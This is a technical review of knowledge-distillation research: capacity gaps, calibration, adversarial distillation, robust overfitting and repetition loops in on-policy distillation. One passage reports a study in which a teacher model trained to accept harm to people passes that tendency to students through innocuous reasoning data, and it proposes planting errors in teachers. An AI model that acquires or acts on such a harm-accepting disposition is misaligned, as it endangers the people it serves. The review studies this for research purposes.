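*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) used label smoothing as a control for small networks that identify which web service an encrypted connection belongs to. One test was to detect connections from services missing from the training data. When those services were similar to the known ones, a student trained without a teacher scored 0.846, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The teacher, a group of five larger networks, scored 0.805, and a student distilled from it at temperature 4 scored 0.788. Abbasi concludes that the distilled student inherited its teacher's weakness.

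But the student with label smoothing scored 0.795, so nearly nine tenths of the drop occurred without a teacher. Softer targets could explain most of it. The control is meant to prevent us from wrongly attributing such a drop to the teacher, a mistake that would be just as easy to make with the T5 student.

The same study includes a small exploratory comparison of student sizes, using one training period. Distillation from the same teacher lowered detection of all unknown services by 0.030 in a narrow student and 0.018 in a wide one, compared with ordinary training at the same width. The harm was greater where the size gap was larger, but it is unclear how much of it came from the teacher because neither width had a label-smoothed student for comparison.

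The T5 experiment allows an even better baseline. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares pairs of students that are identical except that one learns from a teacher's outputs and the other from true labels. In the T5 setting, the oracle can provide both the text and the full next-token probabilities. A 77M student could train for 50 epochs on fixed summaries from the oracle, with the oracle's probabilities as soft targets. It would have no teacher errors to copy, so any rise in the true distance would be overfitting. If the rise was as large as with the 250M teacher, there would be little reason to attribute it to that teacher's errors. The oracle has 3 billion parameters, so the 250M student should be run as well to check whether the even larger size gap adds to the effect.

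A separate control tests whether the student follows its own teacher in particular. Abbasi distilled the same kind of student from either the group of five networks, teacher A, or a single wide network, teacher B, whose accuracy was almost the same. For each connection, every model gave a score for how familiar it looked, and the study measured how well each student's scores correlated with each teacher's. A student trained without a teacher correlated more with A (0.749) than with B (0.707), because averaging five networks makes A's scores more typical. The calculation subtracts this preference:

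shift towards own teacher = (own − other, distilled student) − (own − other, student without a teacher)

The shift was 0.007 for students of A and 0.026 for students of B. Without the subtraction, B's students would still have had a correlation about 0.016 higher with A than with B, and would have seemed to follow the wrong teacher. Both shifts are small, and the one for A's students was indistinguishable from zero in half of the test periods. They also appeared only at temperature 4. At temperature 1, which Tiapkin and colleagues used, neither group of students moved towards its teacher. The temperature 1 result may not carry over to summarisation, because the traffic teachers were about 96% accurate and nearly certain of most answers, while a language model often has several plausible next words.

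With T5, the corresponding test would use two teachers of the same size and distance from the oracle that make different errors. If a student's true distance rises because it copies its teacher's errors, its errors should come to resemble that teacher's more than the other's. Researchers could also plant an error, as Abbasi did by adding a feature to one teacher's training data that gave away the right answer. Students that never saw the feature still became more overconfident under this teacher than under a normal one, although their detection of unknown services improved slightly. With an error planted in a T5 teacher, researchers could check whether the student's probability for that error rises at the same time as its true distance.

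The teachers must also answer the same questions in the same format. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) points out that a mismatch between teacher and student can come from differences in reasoning style, such as the length of explanations, as well as from differences in size.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, controlled for most of this by making two teachers from the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B. They trained one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions with step-by-step explanations. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher had answered it correctly at least once. One version was a control teacher, trained on material in the same format but without the safety content. Its harm avoidance did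 not differ significantly from the original model's. Tang and Yen used the control teacher to choose questions but not to train students.

The students had different base models from the teachers and saw no safety questions during distillation. In later tests, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. The teachers were the same size and nearly equal in accuracy, so neither size nor accuracy can explain the difference. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers made from a Mistral model, so a student won't necessarily pick up the tendency from every teacher.

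Tang and Yen then looked for the tokens responsible. They gave both teachers the same prefix and marked the positions, about 2% of the total, where only the teacher that wrote the text predicted the actual next token. Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the gap between the two Qwen2.5-7B students from 27.7 percentage points to 19.6, while leaving out the same number of random positions reduced it only to 27.1. For another student, Granite-4.1-8B, the gap fell from 23.5 points to 9.5 when the marked positions were left out, but rose to 26.1 when random ones were.

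This method would suit the T5 experiment well, because the oracle shows where the teacher is wrong. Researchers could leave out the positions where the teacher's probabilities differ most from the oracle's and train the 77M student on the rest of the fixed responses. If copied errors cause the rise in true distance, that rise should shrink much more than when researchers leave out the same number of control positions. The control positions should be ones where the teacher is equally uncertain but agrees with the oracle, rather than random ones, since a teacher is likely to be wrong most often where the next word is hard to predict, and a small student may also overfit most there.

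## The capacity gap in larger distillation experiments

The T5-small runs compared two teachers on one dataset, but the idea that a better teacher can produce a worse student is older and rests on much larger experiments. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) trained small image classifiers under teachers of increasing size and found that beyond some point a larger teacher made the student less accurate. The distillation loss also rose as the teacher grew, so the student was copying the larger teachers less closely. Stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem. *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (Mirzadeh et al., 2020) added a medium-sized network that learned from the teacher and then taught the student.

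A rising distillation loss points to underfitting, because over-optimisation would bring the student closer to its teacher and an overfitted student would have a low loss on its training examples. The student may be too small to represent the teacher's behaviour, or it may be large enough but training fails to find suitable weights. A larger teacher could make either problem worse.

### Students that have the capacity and still don't match

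To separate the two causes, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave the teacher and the student the same architecture in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* Such a student can copy its teacher exactly, because it could have the same weights.

This worked with LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits. The teacher had trained on only 200 digits and was about 85% accurate. With enough extra images to learn from, the student gave the same answer as the teacher on over 99% of test images, so it had copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

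It did not work with ResNet-20, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student agreed with its teacher on 79% of its training images after 300 epochs and 83% after 5,000. Switching to another common optimiser lowered the agreement. By the three measurements, this student would count as capacity-limited because its distance from the teacher stayed high even on the training data, although the two networks had the same capacity.

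Stanton and colleagues then moved the student's starting point towards the solution. Writing θ_t for the teacher's final weights and θ_r for random ones, they started the student at

θ_s = λ · θ_t + (1 − λ) · θ_r

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a poor solution. At 0.375, the student reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. Ordinary training therefore failed to find a perfect copy of the teacher, even though one existed.

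This makes optimisation difficulty a confound in every comparison of teacher sizes. When a small student stays far from a large teacher, no student weights are known to match the teacher, so the starting-point test isn't available. Enlarging the student isn't a clean test either, because a larger network may be both easier to train and able to represent more. If poor training is the cause, the student needs a better starting point or optimiser, not more parameters. When Stanton and colleagues used a group of networks as the teacher, they found that a larger student matched it hardly any better.

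They also found that matching the teacher more closely can make a student less accurate. They distilled a ResNet-56 into an identical network and added synthetic images to the training data. With few synthetic images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added more, it agreed with the teacher more often on test images but lost its advantage in accuracy.

That is the pattern of over-optimisation, although it appears as the amount of data increases rather than during one run. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the decline came with more data. Unrealistic images could have caused some of it, but the same images slightly improved a student whose teacher was a group of three networks. That teacher was considerably more accurate than the student, so the student had more to gain from copying it.

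### A law for the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, ran the largest controlled study of the capacity gap in language models. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens from C4, a collection of English web pages. The students learned only from the teacher's next-token probabilities, at temperature 1, and the prefixes came from the web text rather than from responses written by the teacher.

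They measured the loss of every model, including the teachers, on held-out web text. If that text is treated as the ground truth, this loss tracks the forward-KL true distance. The teachers' losses therefore give a measure of their own distance from the truth, which was missing from the T5 experiment.

From 697 runs, they fitted a formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

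L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the student's parameter count, D_S is the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃_S is the loss it would reach if it trained on the same number of tokens without a teacher. The other symbols are fitted constants.

The first term is the teacher's loss, which the student would reach by copying its teacher perfectly. The rest of the formula, after the plus sign, is how far the student falls short of that. The last factor makes the shortfall smaller for larger students and longer training, while the factor L_T^(−c₀), with c₀ about 2.5, makes it larger as the teacher improves. The square bracket varies gradually between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 when the teacher is weak compared with what the student could learn by itself, so the student ends near the teacher's loss. With a strong teacher, the bracket is close to 1 and barely reduces the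 shortfall.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training length affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time can produce the same capacity gap as a large one. This would explain why stopping a large teacher early helped Cho and Hariharan's students.

With the published constants, the formula gives these values for a student with 198 million parameters and 40 billion training tokens:

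| Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| 2.3 | 0.20 | 2.50 |
| 2.1 | 0.39 | 2.49 |
| 1.9 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| 1.7 | 0.85 | 2.55 |

For scale, the study's formula for ordinary training gives a loss of about 2.5 for a model with 546 million parameters and about 2.0 for one with 7.75 billion, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The last row is an extrapolation, because even the largest model in the study would only reach a loss of about 1.9 on 512 billion tokens.

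As the teacher improves from 2.1 to 1.7, the shortfall grows by a little more than the teacher's gain, so the student gets slightly worse. The difference between the third and fourth rows is smaller than the formula's margin of error, since the formula fits the data only to within about 1%, or 0.025 at this level of loss. Busbridge and colleagues also chose an equation that would contain a capacity gap, so the evidence for the gap is in the measured losses, some of which do turn upwards as the teacher improves.

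The equation also can't account for the students in the experiments that beat their teachers. Every factor in the shortfall is positive, so the equation never predicts a lower loss for the student than for the teacher.

### Whether the students could have memorised their data

The English part of C4 has roughly 180 billion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues used half for the teachers and half for the students, so any run longer than 90 billion tokens repeated some text. The longest run went through its half almost six times. They cite evidence that up to four repetitions make little difference in ordinary training, but they can't be sure that this holds for distillation.

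The capacity gap also appears in shorter runs. In one set of experiments, students with 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 4 to 36 billion tokens. They never saw the same text twice, so memorisation can't explain the gap.

Over-optimisation doesn't explain the measurements well either. In every case, the KL divergence between teacher and student was larger for more capable teachers. This suggests that their students, which were also further from the truth, failed to fit them.

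Some of that failure could still be a problem of optimisation. Busbridge and colleagues describe the gap as one in learning capacity, which covers both what a model can represent and how well training can find it. They did rule out the possibility that the strongest teachers just needed a different learning rate, since the same rate worked best for students from 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters under teachers from 546 million to 7.75 billion.

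### Why a poor fit is not a full explanation

A student that is too small for its teacher should stop improving, but it's less obvious why it should get worse. A perfect teacher would give the true probability of every next token. Training on these soft targets would only remove noise from ordinary training, so even a student far too small to match them should do about as well as it would without a teacher, or better. But for the student in the table, ordinary training gives a loss of about 2.55, while the distillation formula gives about 3.2 with a perfect teacher.

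The formula must therefore fail somewhere between the best teachers in the study and a perfect one. If a stronger teacher makes a student worse, the cause must lie in how that teacher still differs from the truth or in how training proceeds, and the student's limited capacity isn't enough to explain it.

Busbridge and colleagues offer a simple model in which the teacher's errors cause the capacity gap. The true function is a sum of independent components. The teacher can use the first *m* of them and the student the first *n*, and each has a limit on the total size of its weights. Data are unlimited, so neither can overfit.

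Suppose the truth has 16 components, each with a weight of 1. The student can use four of them, and the squared weights in either the teacher or the student can add up to at most 4. A teacher with four components gives each its correct weight of 1. A teacher with all 16 has to divide the same total among more components, so it gives each a weight of 0.5.

| | Teacher with 4 components | Teacher with 16 components |
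| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's squared error | 12 | 4 |
| Student's squared distance from the teacher | 0 | 3 |
| Student's squared error | 12 | 13 |

The better teacher produces the worse student. The student's distance from the teacher rises because of the 12 components it can't represent, but its extra error comes entirely from the four it copies perfectly, because the better teacher has the wrong weights for them. A large distance from the teacher therefore doesn't show that a poor fit caused the extra error.

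It is unclear whether language models behave like this. The better teacher would have to be worse at the predictions that the small student can learn, and the study doesn't show that. In a further experiment with small networks on an artificial lookup task, Busbridge and colleagues found the gap both when they made the teacher wider and when they kept its width the same but trained it on more data. These students never saw an example twice, so again they couldn't have memorised the examples.

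The study's calibration measurements give some idea of which errors a student could copy. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, tokens it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. The teachers were off by only about half a percentage point on average, so they had almost no general overconfidence to pass on. A 198-million-parameter student trained on its teacher's full probabilities was also well calibrated on real text. It differed most from its teacher where the teacher was most confident.

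The same kind of student instead became overconfident when it learned only which token the teacher ranked first. Training on 128 billion tokens rather than about 4 billion worsened its calibration on real text but improved its calibration against the teacher's first choices. This looks like over-optimisation in a small student, although calibration captures only part of the true distance and the longer run repeated some text. The flaw in the target was also very simple, since the target presented every prediction as certain.

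### Learning from written reasoning

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) also reported a capacity gap in students that learn from a teacher's written solutions instead of its probabilities. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* accepts that the gap exists but questions whether such experiments resemble real use.

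The main objection is that Li and colleagues compared students only after distillation. The re-examination repeated the experiment on five mathematics benchmarks and added the students' original scores. It found that distillation had made most of the students worse, so comparing teachers mostly shows which of them did less damage.

Li and colleagues had also proposed mixing solutions from different teachers, which appeared to help. But their mixed runs updated the student's weights only a tenth as often as the standard ones. When the number of updates was equal, ordinary distillation from the large teacher did as well or better. This suggests that training itself did part of the damage by moving an already capable student away from good weights. The researchers leave the mechanism open, but such forgetting would differ from overfitting, over-optimisation and lack of capacity.

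The earlier protocol differs from normal practice in two other ways. It kept only problems that both teachers had solved, which removes the extra correct solutions a stronger teacher can offer, and it included students larger than their teachers.

For a more realistic test, the researchers chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning problems, on which the teachers beat the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and each trained on all of its teacher's correct solutions. The researchers counted a task as showing a capacity gap if the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher and this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students.

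With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and eight of those showed the gap. The gap appeared in only two of ten tasks in a comparison of a teacher that writes short solutions with one that writes long ones, and in one of five with two teachers from the Gemma family. The researchers conclude that the gap does not consistently dominate. That is fair across all the comparisons, but in the main comparison, of teacher sizes, the gap appeared in most tasks.

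The average scores show more clearly how much is left of it. These are averages of the published accuracies over all 15 tasks, in per cent:

| Student | 14B teacher, all its solutions | 72B teacher, all its solutions | 14B teacher, shared problems only | 72B teacher, shared problems only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 49.7 | 45.2 | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| 1.5B | 67.2 | 69.6 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| 3B | 74.6 | 76.8 | 74.1 | 72.5 |
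| 7B | 78.4 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 79.2 |

Under the realistic protocol, only the smallest student did better with the smaller teacher, by about 4.4 points. The others did about two points better with the larger one. The larger teacher lost most of its advantage when the problems were restricted to those both teachers had solved, so much of its benefit came from supplying more examples. In one task, completing sequences of brackets, the 72B teacher solved 90 training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49. The average difference between their students fell from 18.5 points to 3.25 when both used the same 44 problems.

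The 0.5B student's preference for the smaller teacher was almost unchanged on shared problems, so the number of examples doesn't explain it. Copied wrong answers are an unlikely cause because the researchers removed every solution with a wrong final answer before training. That leaves underfitting and overfitting. Either is possible, since the student made two passes over at most 150 examples per task. The paper reports only accuracy, but the loss on the training solutions and on held-out solutions from the same teacher would help tell them apart.

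Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task. The researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, but none of the four had shown a gap that the repeats could confirm.

*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents GRACE, a score that aims to predict which teacher will suit a student without training the student on each one. GRACE uses the student's gradients on a sample of the teacher's responses, and needs neither the teacher's probabilities nor any test data. On two mathematics datasets, the score correlated strongly with students' performance after distillation, and the teacher it selected could produce a better student than the most accurate teacher did. The paper also links GRACE to generalisation, through how much the trained student would change if one example were missing. But responses might score badly because the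 student can't fit them or because it would generalise poorly from them, so the score is more useful for choosing a teacher than for explaining a failure.

### When the student is larger than the teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained large OpenAI models on labels from smaller ones. The students usually did better than their teachers but learned some of their errors. Changing the loss so that a student could confidently disagree with the labels improved results on some tasks.

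Busbridge and colleagues trained students on different amounts of text, from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teachers at first reached a lower loss on real text than the teachers had, but with more tokens their loss rose until it matched the teacher's. The researchers' explanation is that a larger student can represent everything the teacher does, so with enough examples it copies the teacher completely, including its errors.

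This is probably the clearest case of over-optimisation in the capacity gap literature, since we know the teacher's own loss and can see the student lose its advantage over the teacher. The longest runs repeated text, which could have contributed. But if the student was only memorising its training text, we would have no particular reason to expect it to end at the teacher's loss, as it would if it was becoming a copy of the teacher.

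More data therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure. Busbridge and colleagues report that Ildiz and colleagues (2024) proved something similar for regression. A student can learn more from a weaker model's labels than from the same number of true labels, but its error doesn't fall at a faster rate as the data grow.

These results suggest that to over-optimise, a student needs enough capacity to represent the teacher's particular error, but not enough to match the whole teacher. Even a much smaller student can learn a simple error, as happened when students copied the certainty of their teacher's first choices. For a small student, a teacher that is slightly overconfident everywhere may therefore do more harm than one that is badly wrong in a few unusual contexts.

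## Adversarial distillation: a stronger teacher that makes the student overfit

In the T5-small runs, the student seemed to overfit only under the larger of its two teachers, but the runs differed in too many other ways to be sure that the teacher was the cause. The evidence is clearer in image classification. Adversarial distillation trains small classifiers to be hard to fool, and the same student trained this way on the same images can overfit badly or hardly at all, depending on its teacher.

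### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training and teaches the model their correct labels. A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under attack, and its clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

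Adversarial distillation replaces the correct labels with a teacher's soft targets. In a common form, the student minimises

KL( t(x) ‖ s(x + δ) )

where *x* is the original image and δ is a small alteration that makes the student do as badly as possible. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), which introduced the method, found that students could acquire most of a robust teacher's robust accuracy, even when they trained only on clean images.

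Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reported that robust test error rose from its lowest point to the end of training by 8.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and by 22.8 points on ImageNet. Training on a teacher's soft targets prevents this with some teachers but not with others.

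### Better teachers with worse students

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, distilled publicly available robust teachers into ResNet-18, a small image classifier. The table shows four of these teachers, each labelled with the name of its paper's first author. All results are for CIFAR-10, and the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

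| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Student's drop from its peak | Teacher's entropy on hard images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.4 points | 0.87 |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.2 points | 1.58 |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.0 points | 0.20 |
| Chen | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.2 points | 1.91 |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. Without a teacher, ResNet-18 reaches 40.9% with ordinary adversarial training and 46.5% with TRADES, a variant that also penalises changes in the model's predictions under attack. Two of the four students therefore did worse than TRADES.

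Teacher size doesn't explain the results in the table, although *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) had already found that a moderately large teacher can be better than a very large one, which looks like the general capacity gap. The Rebuffi teacher is a much larger network than the Gowal teacher and about equally robust, yet its student did almost ten points better. Lee and Chung also tried a teacher that was itself a ResNet-18, and its students averaged 45.4% across six distillation methods, again below TRADES.

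The last column comes from *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026). Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and for ten classes it ranges from 0 (certainty) to 2.3 (an even spread). Lee and Chung argue that a student overfits when its teacher is confident about images that the student can't learn to classify robustly.

### The images that a small student can't learn

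To find these images, Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 models, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and kept the checkpoint of each model with the highest robust test accuracy. Under attack, all 60 models misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images, which the researchers call robustly unlearnable. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a more compact network, and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10.

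They then built training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As this share grew, robust overfitting got worse both without a teacher and with the Gowal teacher. With the Chen teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, so the student did not fit some of the training images.

A test with random labels supports the idea that networks memorise these images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 by ordinary adversarial training. It reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images did severe damage. The correct labels of the unlearnable images evidently did not help the network on new images.

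It's less clear that limited capacity makes the images unlearnable. With ordinary adversarial training, the number of training images missed at the peak falls from 8,360 for ResNet-18 to 2,608 for WRN-34-10, but with the Chen teacher it only falls from 10,464 to 9,682. If the larger network could represent robust features that the smaller one can't, we might expect a bigger improvement with the Chen teacher too. The larger network may instead have memorised more of its training images by the time it peaked, or the Chen teacher's uncertainty may have kept both students from fitting them.

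Other studies disagree about which images cause robust overfitting. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) found almost none when a model trained only on the higher-quality half of the images. But in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022), removing images with a small loss eliminated the overfitting, and removing those with a large loss did not. The findings may be compatible, because an unlearnable image has a small loss once the network has memorised it.

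### How a correct target leads to memorised noise

Lee and Chung's theory uses a two-layer network and two classes. Each input has several patches. One patch carries a signal about the class, and the others contain random noise. In most training examples the signal is a feature *u*, and in a few it is a different feature *v*. The student's weights can't respond to *v*.

One teacher uses only *u*, so it gives each class a probability of one half when an example contains *v*. The other uses both features and is confident and correct on every training example. Neither teacher relies on the noise.

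As with forward KL in language models, the push on the student's score for the correct class equals the teacher's probability for that class minus the student's, which here is measured under attack.

The student learns *u* early under either teacher. Suppose it then gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on examples with *u*, but still about 0.5 on examples with *v*.

| Example | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Remaining upward push |
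| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains *u*, either teacher | About 1 | 0.99 | About 0.01 |
| Contains *v*, confident teacher | About 1 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Contains *v*, uncertain teacher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the confident teacher, the examples with *v* now supply most of the push. The student can't raise its score through *v*, so the only thing left to fit is the noise in those particular examples. This takes longer than learning *u*, because each noise pattern occurs in just one of the *N* training examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the paper's estimates give

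time to memorise noise / time to learn u ≈ N · (α / (σ_n √d))³

where α is the strength of the signal, σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise and *d* is the number of values in a patch. The theory assumes that this ratio is large, so robust test accuracy can rise before it falls.

The main theorem shows that, with high probability, the student learns *u* under both teachers but is robust only under the uncertain one. Under the uncertain teacher, its responses to the noise stay near their initial size and its robust test error approaches zero. Under the confident teacher, it memorises the noise in at least one example with *v*, and its robust test error is at least about one half, no better than guessing. This happens even though every test example contains *u*, which the student has learned.

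A rough calculation shows how memorising one noise pattern can do so much harm. Suppose the student responds to that pattern with strength 1, about as strongly as to the signal. New random noise hardly triggers the response, because it rarely resembles the memorised pattern. But an attacker who can change every value in a patch by ε can match the pattern's signs, producing a response of about 0.8 · ε/σ_n. The theorem assumes that ε is much larger than σ_n, so this response is much stronger than the response to the signal.

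Real networks lose robustness in a similar way. About 10% of CIFAR-10 test images were robust at the peak of ordinary adversarial training but not at the end. The final network still classified over 95% of these images correctly when they were unaltered.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires *d* to be larger than a multiple of N², and the number of examples with *v* to be at most about the logarithm of *d*. CIFAR-10 is far outside this range, with 3,072 colour values per image, 50,000 training images and thousands of unlearnable ones. Lee and Chung's simulation, with 100 values per patch and 200 examples, is also outside it. Both showed the predicted pattern, so the effect may depend on these conditions less than the proof does.

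A more questionable assumption is that the attack during training changes only the signal patch, whereas the attack at test time can change everything. The student therefore never trains against attacks through the noise. Lee and Chung present this as an idealised setting in which the failure still happens, but the restriction also makes memorised noise easier to exploit than in real adversarial training. It doesn't explain the difference between the teachers, since it applies to both. The guarantee for the uncertain teacher also holds only for a limited training time, though that time is longer than the confident teacher's student takes to memorise noise.

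In the theorem, the confident teacher is robust and can classify examples that the other teacher can't. It harms this student only because the student can't represent *v*. If the student could, it would be able to fit those examples through their signal and wouldn't need to fit noise.

In real networks, the evidence that the pairing matters is weaker. The smaller network, MobileNet-V2, has 72% more unlearnable images than ResNet-18, so a confident teacher should hurt it more, but the 2025 study did not consistently find this. Averaged over six established methods, MobileNet-V2 students of the Gowal teacher ended 4.3 points below TRADES, and ResNet-18 students 4.6 points below. With the Bartoldson teacher, the shortfalls were 4.4 points for MobileNet-V2 and 3.3 for ResNet-18.

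Changing the strength of the attack gives better support. When the attacker can change colour values by only 2, the unlearnable set for ResNet-18 shrinks to 38 images, and the students of all four teachers finish between 79.5% and 81.4%. At the usual limit of 8, the students range from 41.9% to 55.5%, so teachers that are nearly harmless under the weaker attack become harmful. However, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows that robust overfitting is also milder under weak attacks in ordinary adversarial training, so other explanations would also predict some of this difference.

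### Overfitting that goes away with a different teacher

Lee and Chung compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one under five distillation methods. They used a larger Gowal model, with 66.1% robust accuracy, and a larger Chen model, with 57.7%. These are the average results for the ResNet-18 students:

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.06 | 1.88 |
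| Robust training accuracy at the end | 95.7% | 83.1% |
| Robust test accuracy at its peak | 49.7% | 55.5% |
| Robust test accuracy at the end | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Clean test accuracy at the end | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The confident teacher's students show the usual signs of overfitting: a wide gap between training and test accuracy, and a fall in test accuracy late in training. Changing the teacher almost eliminates the fall, without new images or shorter training. The students were not copying the first teacher's mistakes, though a developer might infer that from the effect of changing teachers. Confident teachers mostly give the right answer on these images, even under attack. Stopping early would recover only 7.2 of the 12.5 points between the two groups.

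The confident teacher may be failing to prevent the overfitting rather than causing it. In the theory, its targets on examples with *v* are nearly the same as hard labels. The student of the smaller Gowal teacher ended at 41.1%, close to the 40.9% from ordinary adversarial training. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to memorising hard labels, which is consistent with the teacher only failing to prevent it.

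The two teachers also differ in size and accuracy, so swapping them doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. Two other experiments come closer. In one, Lee and Chung took two teachers from a single ResNet-18 training run, one at its peak and one at the end, and trained new ResNet-18 students on each. The peak teacher reduced overfitting and the final one made it worse. The teachers had no more capacity than the students, so the harmful confidence probably came from memorisation. A teacher can therefore make its student overfit even without features beyond the student's capacity.

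The other experiment, from their 2025 study, mixed increasing amounts of the true label into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs. The targets became more accurate, but the students overfitted more. This is the clearest evidence that confident targets cause the overfitting, since the teacher, student and images stayed the same. The mixing raised confidence on every image, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the unlearnable ones are responsible. A direct test would compare softening a confident teacher's targets only on those images with softening them only on an equal number of others.

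Lee and Chung also propose choosing teachers by their entropy on the unlearnable images. Across 19 teachers, this entropy had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's own accuracy was a poor predictor. They didn't compare it with the teacher's entropy on all training images, which might predict the student's robust accuracy just as well.

### How much applies to language models

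The size of the effect in these experiments is not much evidence about ordinary language-model distillation. Developers don't usually attack a language model's inputs during distillation, so clean accuracy is the closer comparison, and the two groups of students differed by less than a point on that measure. In the theory, too, memorised noise does little harm until an attacker exploits it.

But the gradient argument doesn't depend on an attack. Suppose a teacher confidently predicts a name in a summary because it has connected two distant parts of the article, and the student is too small to make that connection. If the same summary comes up 50 times, the student can memorise the name for that article. This could explain why the 77M T5 student overfitted only on fixed data, but so could the simpler regression account.

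Choosing an uncertain teacher would also do more harm in language than in image classification. Each CIFAR-10 image has one correct label, which the student could get from the dataset if the teacher's prediction were uncertain. In the T5 runs, the student learned only from the teacher during distillation, so it could not have learned the name from a teacher whose prediction of it was uncertain.

The T5 set-up would allow the test that is missing for images. Researchers could find the tokens that several 77M students still predict badly at their best checkpoints, and raise the teacher's temperature only at those positions. As a control, they could raise it instead at an equal number of other positions where the teacher is just as confident. If confident supervision of unlearnable tokens causes the overfitting, the late rise in distance from the original teacher should shrink much more with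 the first change than with the control.

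## Repetition loops in on-policy distillation

In the T5 experiment, fresh responses from either the teacher or the student prevented the late rise in true distance. In later experiments on mathematical reasoning, the students generated the fresh responses, so their own tendencies determined what they trained on. These students fell into repetition loops.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

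In on-policy distillation, the student receives a prompt and writes a whole response, sampling one token at a time. The teacher then reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token after the same prefix. In the most common version, each token *y* gets the score

a = ln( t(y) / s(y) )

where *t* and *s* are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The update makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new responses with its new weights.

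On-policy distillation is popular because when people use a student model, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and training on teacher-written responses gives it no practice at that.

At any one prefix, the average of −a over the tokens the student might write is the reverse KL, so these updates reduce

distance = average over responses y written by the student of Σ_i ln( s(y_i | x, y_<i) / t(y_i | x, y_<i) )

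The student both writes the prefixes and predicts the tokens, so this distance can fall in two ways. The student's predictions can move closer to the teacher's, or the student can write different text on which the two models already agree.

Suppose the reverse KL is 0.5 per token in ordinary reasoning and 0.0004 per token in a repetition loop. If loops grow from 10% to 50% of the student's tokens, the average falls from 0.45 to 0.25, even though the student's predictions are no better after any prefix. Loops are less likely to lower the total reverse KL for a response, because the total falls only if they replace reasoning. Adding 1,000 loop tokens to 1,000 reasoning tokens halves the average but slightly increases the total.

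### The teacher continues the loop

*Mismatch Matters* tested this with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training, as the student. The student made one pass through about 17,000 mathematics problems and wrote four responses to each. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of responses containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% after.

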